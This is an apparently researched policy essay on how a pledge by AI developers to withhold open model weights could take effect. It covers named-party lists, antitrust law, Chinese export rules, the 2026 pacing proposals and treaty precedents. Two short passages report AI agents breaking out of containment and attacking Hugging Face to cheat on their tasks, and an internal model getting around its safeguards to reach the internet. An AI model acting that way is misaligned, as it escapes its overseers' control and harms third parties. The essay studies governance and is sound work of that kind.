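An administrator could instead rerun the rule every six months, dropping companies whose best model had fallen more than a year behind and adding new ones near the frontier. This would keep the list current, but it could postpone entry into force forever. Suppose one newcomer qualifies every six months, and each takes a year to complete board approval and legal review. At least one newcomer would always still be deciding, so companies that had already accepted would keep waiting, even if every company eventually accepts.

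Companies could also manipulate a list that is revised. A company that wanted to avoid blame for blocking the pledge could delay a release or refuse to let outsiders test its model until the cut-off had passed. One that wanted bargaining power could hurry a release or allow testing before the cut-off. The tests also change, and Raschka used a separate progress index because the evaluations in the better-known one differ between versions.

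A compromise would fix the rule for listing companies when the text is ready and apply it twice. Companies would learn whether they were on the list when the rule was first applied, on the day the pledge opens for signature. The second application, perhaps nine months later, would remove companies that no longer qualified, add newcomers, and make the list final. Developers that reached the frontier after that could not delay the pledge's entry into force. The companies bound by the pledge would need some other protection against them, such as a right to suspend their own promises if an outsider published a comparable model.

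### Who can bind a developer

The board of an American developer can normally commit the company to withholding a product, subject to the law on agreements among rivals. A Chinese developer needs its government to at least tolerate such a commitment. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) carries a Reuters report that Chinese authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about possible limits on overseas access to the most advanced models. The talks also covered unreleased models.

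The October proposals would still allow open releases. A spokesperson for the commerce ministry told Xinhua (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, that companies making AI technology open-source would get automatic licences, which would let them export as soon as they had reported it. Technology already public would fall outside the controls. Foreign customers could keep using a restricted model through an app or an online service, which would not count as exporting the technology.

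None of this obliges a Chinese company to publish anything, and Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max a month later. But promising American competitors never to publish would be politically different from withholding a model for commercial reasons. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that President Xi called in a July speech for the country to encourage open source and also for security and controllability, and concludes that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two. A pledge that Chinese developers signed on their own might not last once the government decides, whichever way it decides.

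The licensing system would also let Beijing impose the restraint by itself. If the ministries stopped granting automatic licences for the strongest models, all five Chinese companies on the draft list, and any newcomer, would have to stop publishing them abroad. The pledge may therefore depend on one Chinese decision rather than five. In that case, the draft list requires four independent decisions, by Beijing, Meta, Amazon and Mistral. If each has a 90 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all agree is 66 percent, compared with 43 percent if all eight companies decide independently. But a refusal by Beijing would remove five companies at once.

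Moving abroad would be difficult for a Chinese developer. Notice No. 48 of China's commerce and science ministries (2026) has required companies to register certain exports since 16 October, pending the final rules. The requirement covers licensing a listed technology for use abroad and any change that makes a foreign entity the technology's owner or actual controller. A company that put its models under a new parent in Singapore would therefore have to register the change, and it might need a licence under the final rules. The founders could still leave and start a new company elsewhere, which would not be on the entry-into-force list.

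Naming states would deal with several of these problems. A promise by China or the United States could cover every developer in the country, including start-ups, spin-offs and companies that changed their names. Naming states would also require fewer acceptances, because the eight companies come from only three countries. If each of the three governments were about 75 percent likely to accept, the chance that all three would accept would match the 43 percent chance for all eight companies.

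The American government may be well below that. Mozilla reports that Washington considered a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and rejected it. A government that has just rejected a rule for its own companies is unlikely to accept it in an agreement with China, although AsiaOne notes that the two countries set up a dialogue and an incident channel for advanced AI in September. A promise by states also stops covering a developer that moves to a country outside the agreement, whereas a company that relocates stays on a list of companies.

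It seems better to name the state if its government already controls releases, and to name the companies if they are freer to decide and more willing to join than their government. The list would then include China as a state and Meta, Amazon and Mistral as companies. If China rejected this unequal format, the pledge could name China's five developers instead and require each acceptance to include a written statement from the commerce ministry that it does not object.

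### An agreement among rivals to withhold products

States can agree to limit what they build without breaking competition law, but companies that do the same may be forming a cartel. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines this risk for a joint pause in AI development. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, without hearing any justification, such as agreements among competitors to limit output. A pause looks like an agreement of this kind, since competitors would promise each other to stop developing and releasing products.

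Arguing that the agreement makes people safer may not defeat an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act rests on Congress's judgement that competition gives better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and suits by state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal enforcement policy.

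A pledge on open weights is narrower than a pause. Developers could keep building models and selling access to them, so they could argue that they were restricting only one way of distributing a product. This might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason. But the harm to customers would be easy to show. Mozilla found in September that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a common index, at 60 percent of the price. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell closed models, joined the list, they would be agreeing with their cheapest competitors that those competitors should withdraw their best products.

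A named-party list makes the legal problem worse because it provides evidence of an agreement. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named them all as addressees and asked them to impose the same restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The Supreme Court had no direct proof that the distributors had agreed among themselves, but it inferred that they had, partly because each knew that the others had received the same proposal and that acting alone would cost it business. A named-party list would put both facts in writing, along with the terms and the starting date. Felstead argues more generally that the commitment, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause work would also prove an unlawful agreement.

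The risk depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, two AI governance researchers, have proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the others pause work on similar models. They investigate the capability, reduce the danger and resume once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The scheme comes in four versions, each of which has a counterpart for open weights:

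| Version of the pausing scheme | Counterpart for open weights | Antitrust risk, following Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Each company announces its own policy on weights | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers agree with one another to pause | Listed companies sign a pledge that starts when all have accepted | High, possibly illegal per se |
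| Each developer contracts separately with a shared auditor | Each company makes its promise to an auditor, which announces the start when it holds all of them | Lower, but the promises still work like a joint restriction |
| The law requires developers to pause | A statute forbids publication above a set level of capability | Mostly gone, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

A named-party list needs the second or third version. The auditor could keep the companies from negotiating directly and also serve as the depositary. But each company would still be promising to withhold its weights if its listed rivals did the same, and a court could treat the separate contracts as one agreement among the companies.

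In September 2026, Sam Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety, as ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. This fits Felstead's analysis for decisions a company makes alone. OpenAI can admit outside evaluators, or keep a model closed, without anyone's permission. The same reasoning doesn't cover a promise that takes effect only when named competitors have made it too.

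Before signing, companies could use the Justice Department's business review procedure to describe a planned agreement and learn whether the department currently intends to challenge it. A favourable answer would not bind private plaintiffs or the states. By June the department and the Federal Trade Commission had opened a joint inquiry into guidance on collaboration among competitors, and several respondents asked them to protect joint safety work. Felstead would like new guidelines on when courts should judge a pause under the rule of reason, but guidelines would not give companies immunity from private lawsuits either. The labs have been raising the matter in Washington, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

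Congress could provide firmer protection. Felstead considers a statutory duty to stop at set capability thresholds the cleanest solution, but also the least likely to come soon. It would make a voluntary pledge partly unnecessary for American companies. A narrow antitrust exemption would let companies choose whether to join and protect those that did. One model is the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement approved under the act. The government must first find a threat to national defence or preparedness, and the attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose.

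Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI labs. Companies that sell closed models, for example, would profit from an open-release pledge whether or not it made anyone safer. A narrower exemption could guard against this by covering only models that test above a set level of danger and by expiring unless Congress renewed it. It could also bar the companies from discussing prices or weaker models.

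EU competition law would also be a concern. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements that limit production or technical development, unless they bring benefits that consumers share and restrict no more than necessary. This would apply to Mistral and to any other signatory whose models Europeans use. For Chinese companies, an order from their own government may be the best protection. Two Chinese vitamin C makers lost an American price-fixing case in 2013 and owed about $147 million. In 2021 an appeals court deferred to Chinese law, which had required the companies to coordinate, and threw out the judgment out of respect for a foreign state.

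## What AI developers have pledged, and on what conditions

AI developers have made many safety promises without waiting for an antitrust exemption. The promises of 2026 mostly concern how fast companies develop new models, or the safety controls around them. None of the promises below commits a developer to withholding its weights if others do the same, but they show how developers behave when one company's restraint depends on another's. How close each promise comes to a participation condition depends on whom it names, what others must do first, who decides whether they have done it, and what happens if one of them refuses.

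### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. This promise could cover releasing open weights, since that is one way to deploy a model. Each company set its own level and largely judged for itself whether a model had reached it.

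The first signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.AI. No company's promises depended on the others keeping theirs. By December 2025, Mistral and Z.AI were still missing from METR's list of twelve companies with published safety policies, and the commitments set no penalty for failing to publish one.

### Conditions without names

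Under a proposal published in May 2026, individual researchers, rather than companies, would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for a set number of months. The pause would start once a quota of researchers at every frontier lab had made the same promise. During it, they could take leave or do only safety research. A website would show the number of signatures at each lab, without naming the labs, so that signatories could see how close the pause was to starting. The proposal's provisional list of labs was OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

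This scheme is the closest of those described here to a named-party list, because one lab below its quota would hold up the other six. Suppose each of the seven labs has 500 researchers and the quota is 20 percent, or 100 signatures per lab. If four labs collect 200 signatures each and three collect only 25 each, 875 of the 3,500 researchers, or 25 percent, have signed. A 20 percent quota for the whole group would then be met and the stoppage would begin, with four labs losing 200 researchers each while their three competitors lost only 25 each. A quota in every lab prevents this, but it lets the staff of the least willing lab block the stoppage.

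The staff would also take personal risks that a company's board would not. They could lose their jobs, and foreign researchers on some American visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might attract government scrutiny. A stoppage would also achieve less as AI systems take over more of the research.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 4 June that two Anthropic executives, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, had called for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other frontier labs in several countries verifiably did the same. According to EM360Tech, it also wanted clear rules on when a pause would begin, when it would end and who would check compliance.

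In a passage quoted in a commentary on Amodei's later essay, Anthropic said that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but would not produce the wider deliberation that is missing. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that Anthropic planned to spend the following months discussing with governments, researchers and rivals whether a coordinated slowdown could work.

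Anthropic's statement gave more detail on how a stop would be verified than on which developers had to stop. Suppose OpenAI, Google and Alibaba all stopped and outside inspectors confirmed it, while Meta carried on. The condition might seem to be met, since these are three well-resourced developers in two countries, but Anthropic could answer that Meta was also at the frontier. A list of names would have settled in advance whether Meta had to stop too.

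The nonbinding July petition *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. One signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing such tools before the government got involved. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed. Meta's chief executive rejected a coordinated slowdown two months later, so a senior employee's signature is a poor guide to what the company will accept.

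On 3 September five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier AI laboratories to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). The labs would negotiate it jointly, and third parties could verify it. The legislators did not say which labs they meant or what should happen if one declined to take part. Taken literally, a framework that every frontier lab must agree to gives each lab a veto, but without a list the public cannot tell which labs have one.

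### The essay of 12 September

The legislators were responding partly to reports of AI agents hacking real companies. That summer a large group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a contained environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, in order to cheat on their assigned tasks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that more capable agents with similar faults could cause catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps, each with different conditions:

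- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators would check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever others did, and called on governments to require it of the other companies.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, for legal reasons.
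- The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as possible and with attention to the difficulty of verifying compliance.

The steps did not have to happen in strict order, and pacing did not mean stopping training. Amodei named METR as a possible evaluator but did not say which companies, or how many, had to join the second step.

The other large labs responded within hours. Berkowitz records that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared at 10 a.m. Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised in the same reply that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too. The blogger Manton Reece reproduced Altman's reply that day in a post also titled *Pacing the Frontier*. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said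 the details "need working through".

Altman's promise about evaluators was the only specific commitment in the three replies. Musk and Hassabis endorsed an essay that contained one unilateral promise and two proposals for negotiation, without saying which parts they accepted. Two months later, Leicht (2026) was still complaining in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant or how it would work. Drafters cannot set a start date for an undefined duty, however many companies endorse it.

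### The limit set by China

Amodei also limited the second step, writing that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slowed by more, Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them. The democracies could therefore begin slowing down before Chinese developers agreed to anything, but Chinese progress would limit how long the slowdown could last.

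The same essay says that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. In November, Amodei said that American companies were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Even a twelve-month lead would allow only a one-year delay, the shortest he wanted. A two-year delay would require China to slow down too, or the United States to find another way to stay ahead.

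The lead may be even shorter. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot AI would have caught up with the publicly available closed models in about three months if those models had stopped improving on 3 December and the company had kept up its recent pace. Counting unreleased American models could lengthen the lead, but outsiders cannot measure them.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, rejects this way of measuring the lead and argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI does more of the research, Parrack argues, that computing power can run more AI researchers and experiments, so the United States could slow down for a while without losing its position. Parrack also considers how the argument might fail, for instance if China pooled its computing power and American companies could not, or if export controls stopped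 working.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's second essay as saying that the United States had other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backed three bills for this purpose. Governments therefore have some control over a limit set by a rival's progress. Such a limit is also harder to assess than a list of signatures, because people disagree about how large the lead is and what to measure.

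### Meta's refusal

Mark Zuckerberg had answered by 16 September, writing that each company had both a duty and a reason to go no faster than it safely could, according to ABC News. He added that companies could act on this alone and already faced "significant liability" for harm. Meta had delayed its Muse AI agent for several months to make it safe, and he wrote, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would."

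Zuckerberg held that a company should slow down when its own model required it, whatever its rivals did. He was therefore objecting less to restraint than to making it depend on rivals. His position leaves little room for any participation condition. It is also a weak answer to competition, because a careful company could still lose customers to a careless one. Amodei argues in his second essay that liability should remain but cannot ensure safety by itself. Mowshowitz agrees, arguing that the incentives are not aligned.

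Martin observed on 15 September, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, that the companies calling for coordination saw the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without assurance that the other would not take advantage. Both were preparing to go public, and AI stocks fell that week. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the two companies to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their proposal was just "another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt.

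### The White House accord and the Paris Call

Zuckerberg soon helped arrange an industry agreement of his own. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation he had at a state dinner for President Xi. Stan reports that Zuckerberg was speaking with House Speaker Mike Johnson and later circulated a draft, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September.

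The one-page accord called for four layers of safety controls, along with internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). It was voluntary and "morally binding", and it left room for later legislation. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, likewise describes commitments about how each company supervises itself. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Stan notes that the accord set no penalties or timeline.

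Those terms suited Meta's position, because it could sign without promising to slow down or making its conduct depend on a rival's. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed the accord, but their companies did not sign, and the other six went ahead without them. Zuckerberg called it "an accord that the whole industry could come to", so the signatories clearly hoped more companies would join, but they did not make the accord's start depend on it.

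The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November, worked the same way. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they did not agree on any deadlines or common limits on risk.

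Microsoft signed in Paris but not in Washington, while Google and Meta did the opposite. No company could delay either text by not signing it, so two overlapping groups of companies made different promises.

### What Anthropic did on its own

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which covers both proposals for legislation and steps Anthropic had already taken. He asks for laws on risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Under the pacing law, the government would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Rivals would not have to consent, because the law would bind them all.

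Anthropic's own steps did not depend on anyone else. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company:

- delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety;
- promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors;
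- postponed the full internal use of one frontier model, and paused the general release of new ones.

Amodei said the training delay had let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. He also said that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends. Suppose a lab takes 90 days to build each frontier model with the help of the previous one. A 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by up to 16 percent, to 104 days. A 60-day wait would lengthen it by up to 67 percent, and a 90-day wait could double it. The real effect would be smaller, because the lab could keep using the older model during the wait.

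In the essay, Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he adds that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". That promise doesn't depend on anyone else stopping, although only Anthropic would decide when its belief had changed.

Amodei also explains why a company might act before its rivals agree. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company adopts a safety practice, recruits cite it when they turn down other employers, and those employers then take an interest in it. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators came two and a half hours after Anthropic's, which fits the idea that one company's example can influence another. But Altman said that OpenAI had already been discussing pacing for weeks, so Anthropic's promise may only have hastened OpenAI's.

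A practice may be weak even when others copy it. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that banks heed their supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties. METR cannot impose penalties, but it can publish what it finds. In November it reported that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

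### The pledges compared

The table includes proposals and requests as well as actual promises, because they show which conditions people have considered.

| Pledge or proposal | Subject | Who is named | What others must do first | Who decides | If one refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Safety frameworks; open weights only indirectly | The signatories | Nothing | Each company | The others' promises stand |
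| Staff pledge proposal, May 2026 | Pace | Seven labs, provisionally | A quota of staff in every lab must sign | Whoever runs the website | The stoppage does not start |
| Anthropic's statement, June 2026 | Pace | No developers | Several must verifiably slow down or stop, in several countries | Not settled | Unclear |
| Staff petition, July 2026 | Pace | The US government, as the body asked to act | Nothing; it is a request | Not applicable | Not applicable |
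| State legislators' call, 3 September | Pace | "All" frontier labs, none by name | Negotiate a framework jointly | Third parties would verify compliance | Unclear |
| Embedded evaluators, 12 September | Oversight | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Nothing | Evaluators report; the company acts | The others can go ahead |
| Amodei's coordinated pacing, 12 September | Pace | Companies in democracies, none by name | Agree on standards and limits | Not settled | Unclear |
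| White House accord, 29 September | Safety controls | Six signatories | Nothing | Mostly each company, with audits | The others go ahead |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Testing and incident alerts | The signatories | Nothing | Not settled | The others go ahead |
| Anthropic's delay and waiting period, 30 November | Pace | Anthropic | Nothing | Anthropic | Not applicable |

Developers' promises either took effect regardless of what others did or had conditions too vague to apply. None included a list of named parties. The staff proposal had something similar, but it did not require the consent of the employers it named.

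Most of the 2026 entries concern pace, and the rest concern oversight, testing or controls. A company could keep all of these promises and still publish the weights of its best model, provided it had first done the checks it promised. Withholding weights, even forever, would not limit how fast a company could develop new models.

### What a list would have changed

If each pledge had required acceptance by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, the Seoul commitments would have taken effect on the first day, because all five signed them. The White House accord would also have taken effect immediately. The Paris Call would not have taken effect, because Google and Meta did not join. A joint slowdown would have failed because Meta refused, and Anthropic would still be waiting to admit its evaluators because Meta has not promised to do the same.

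If the list had also included Microsoft and Amazon, the White House accord would not have taken effect either, and only the Seoul commitments would have. Adding Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would have blocked the Seoul commitments as well, because none of the three signed in Seoul.

The two pledges that pass the five-company test required little that Meta opposed. In both, each company mainly promised to supervise itself. An entry-into-force list would have allowed these pledges to take effect but blocked the more demanding steps, including the work of Anthropic's evaluators. The public would then not have seen the evaluators' report on faster progress.

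This assumes that every company would have made the same choice under a different rule. Microsoft and Amazon could stay out of the accord without stopping it. If a list had made their signatures necessary, they would have been blocking an agreement that the president wanted to sign that day, and they might have given in. They might equally have used that power to ask for changes, or the drafters might have dropped them from the list. Meta's case is clearer because Zuckerberg objected to coordination itself and repeated the objection in October.

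The record is less encouraging for a pledge on open weights than the endorsements of 12 September suggest, because support for restraint has come mainly from companies that already keep their strongest models closed. The leaders who endorsed slower development run Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind. None of these is among the eight companies on the draft list for open-release restraint, whose decisions would determine whether the pledge takes effect. Of those eight, only Meta and Amazon had a part in the autumn's events described here. Meta refused to coordinate, and Amazon did not sign the accord. The other six, five Chinese developers and Mistral, made none of these promises in 2026.

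### Whether one refusal ends a slowdown

After Meta released its Muse Wonder models in October, Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, quoted an X user who said that "One defection breaks the entire strategy" because everyone else then has to speed up. In Forlini's version of the argument, if every company but Meta slowed down, the slowdown could be only as effective as Meta's participation allowed, which might mean no slowdown at all.

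Later events do not support the strongest version of this claim. Zuckerberg had refused by 16 September and confirmed his refusal in October, when Meta also said that it had reached the frontier. Anthropic nevertheless admitted METR, delayed its training and adopted the waiting period. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. A company may also slow down because of its own accident, whatever its rivals do. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards to reach the internet.

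Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, so investors did not obviously object to it either. One day's trading can have many causes, but the rise counts against the idea that a listed company cannot risk even a short delay.

Still, Zuckerberg's refusal may have kept the slowdown small. No joint limit on pace followed the September endorsements, and Anthropic adopted at most a quarter of the waiting period it recommended for everyone. The Straits Times links the shorter period to investor pressure and the race with other labs. Meta was only one of the competitors, so it is impossible to say how long Anthropic would have waited if Zuckerberg had agreed. METR's finding can't be used to estimate this, because it compares Anthropic with its position a year earlier and was published before the waiting period began.

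Whether one company's refusal to slow down defeats the others' restraint depends partly on how far behind that company is. Amodei says that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If a lab is 90 days ahead of a rival that keeps going, a six-week delay leaves it about 48 days ahead, and a second would leave it about six. Companies that are ahead can therefore still delay without losing their lead, but only for a limited time.

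Refusing to withhold weights can do more damage. Between October and the start of December, Meta, Moonshot AI and Amazon each published a leading open model. The weakest-link argument is right about any misuse that just one of those models makes possible, because each company could have defeated a pledge by the other two to withhold their weights.

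## Other participation rules and what they trade away

A list naming every developer protects each of them from holding back alone, but a single refusal keeps the pledge from taking effect. Drafters of treaties and constitutions have often accepted less protection so that fewer parties could block the agreement.

### A short list plus a number

The Non-Proliferation Treaty commits most of the world to do without nuclear weapons, but its entry-into-force clause names only three governments. Article IX required ratification by the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union, the United States and any forty other signatories, so only the three named governments could each block the treaty alone (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970 (International Atomic Energy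 Agency, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 1970).

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force about twenty months after it opened for signature because its list of required ratifiers left out the states that would be hard to bring in. France and China had both tested nuclear weapons by then but did not join until 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's list includes all five.

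Joining was also easy for the three named governments because the treaty let them keep their weapons, while most of the other parties promised never to acquire any. An AI pledge would instead ask the most of the named developers, because those most worth naming have the most to give up. Suppose the pledge names A and B and requires any two of the other four. If it starts with four members, A and B get 0.4 each in the additive example and the two outsiders get 2.4. Only C, D, E and F can hope to be outsiders, so A and B may ask for something in return for being named.

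The pledge would still be more likely to start than if all six developers had to join. If each is 90 percent likely to join, independently of the others, the chance that A, B and at least two more join is about 81 percent, compared with 53 percent for all six. But the short list has to contain the right names, and one drawn up in November 2026 would probably have left out Amazon.

### A number alone

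The delegates who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 had seen single states block the import duty. They made ratification by any nine states enough to establish the Constitution "between the States so ratifying the Same" (Center for the Study of the American Constitution, *United States Constitution, Article VII*, 2024).

The same centre's *The Magical Number Nine and the Ratification of the Constitution* (2022) describes the bargaining over how many states would have to ratify. James Wilson of Pennsylvania proposed seven and later eight. Only Maryland voted to require all thirteen, and a proposal for ten lost by seven states to four. Edmund Randolph of Virginia favoured nine partly because people were used to it from the Articles of Confederation, which required the consent of nine states to declare war, borrow money or ratify a treaty.

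The US Constitution needed ratification by nine of the thirteen states, so it took five to block it. The National Constitution Center notes that this rule kept a few states, Rhode Island in particular, from stopping the Constitution. But under a numerical threshold, every state counts equally. New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify in June 1788, before Virginia or New York, and without New York the new union would have been split in two. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania had foreseen something like this and suggested a higher threshold if the ratifying states did not border one another.

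If any five of six developers were enough, the agreement would take effect about 89 percent of the time, again assuming each has a 90 percent chance of joining. But the missing developer could be the one with the best open model. The five gain nothing from restraint if the sixth publishes a model that does all the harm by itself, whereas nine of the thirteen states could form a working government without the other four.

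### A share of the total

The Kyoto Protocol's threshold, 55 percent of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions, gave no country a veto at first. The official table from the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) put the United States at 36.1 percent and Russia at 17.4 percent, so the other countries could reach 63.9 percent without the United States or 82.6 percent without Russia.

The United States signed in 1998 but never ratified, and in 2001 President Bush rejected the protocol. Russia's ratification then became essential, because the other remaining countries together had only 46.5 percent. Australia, with 2.1 percent, also held back. Without the United States and Australia, Japan (8.5 percent) and Germany (7.4 percent) could each have blocked entry into force too, but both had ratified by early June 2002. United Nations records show that Russia ratified on 18 November 2004, which raised the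 total from 44.4 to 61.8 percent. The protocol entered into force ninety days later, more than seven years after its adoption.

The clause explains only part of the delay, because governments did not finish the detailed rules until the Marrakesh Accords of November 2001. The United Nations history of the protocol credits those accords with opening the way to ratification. Still, the case shows how a share rule can create new vetoes as parties drop out.

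The same thing can happen with developers. Suppose A to F account for 35, 20, 15, 12, 10 and 8 percent of whatever the drafters decide to measure:

| Threshold | Developers with a veto | Most that can stay outside |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 40%, such as B, D and F |
| 70% | A | 30%, such as D, E and F |
| 85% | A and B | 15%, C alone |
| 95% | All six | Nobody |

With a 70 percent threshold, A, B and C are enough to start the pledge, but it can never start without A. If each developer is 90 percent likely to join, the pledge starts about 88 percent of the time, nearly as often as under the any-five rule. If B refuses, the other five hold 80 percent, and C and D each gain a veto because losing either would take the total below 70 percent.

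### What the share should measure

A share rule suits carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same harm whoever emits it. Published weights are harder to add up, and each obvious measure has a serious fault:

- Downloads are easy to count, but a company can inflate them with automated requests. A small old model may also have more downloads than a dangerous new one.
- Computing power indicates who could train a frontier model. It would give the largest shares to companies that may never publish one.
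- Drafters could count the days in the past year on which each developer had the best open model. These shares add up to 100 percent, but a close second gets nothing.

A better measure of commercial pressure seems to be the computing time customers use to run each developer's frontier-level open models. Hosting companies could report it, but nobody would see what people run on their own machines. No share is adequate for misuse that a single release makes possible, because F, with 8 percent of the total, could still publish the model that enables it.

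Drafters also have to choose a date for the figures. Article 21 of the Paris Agreement, as reproduced by Lewik, a site of legal definitions, requires 55 parties with 55 percent of global greenhouse gas emissions. It uses the latest figures governments had reported by the day they adopted the agreement. Fixed figures for AI would go out of date much faster. But if the administrator kept updating them, a developer could increase its share, and perhaps gain a veto, by publishing more weights.

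### Waivers

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, sets very strict conditions for entry into force in Article 29 (*Treaty of Tlatelolco*, 2002, published by OPANAL, the agency the treaty created). Every eligible state in the region must ratify, outside countries with territories there must accept one protocol, all nuclear powers must accept another, and agreements on inspections must be in place. But any signatory can waive these requirements, "wholly or in part", and bring the treaty into force for itself.

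El Salvador did this after Mexico had ratified, and according to Military Wiki the treaty took effect on 22 April 1968, fourteen months after the signing ceremony. According to a US State Department account, *Latin America Nuclear Free Zone Treaty (1967)*, the treaty was in force for 23 states at the start of 1989. Argentina had not ratified by then, and Cuba had not signed. The count seems to include Brazil and Chile, which had ratified without waiving the conditions and were not bound until 1994.

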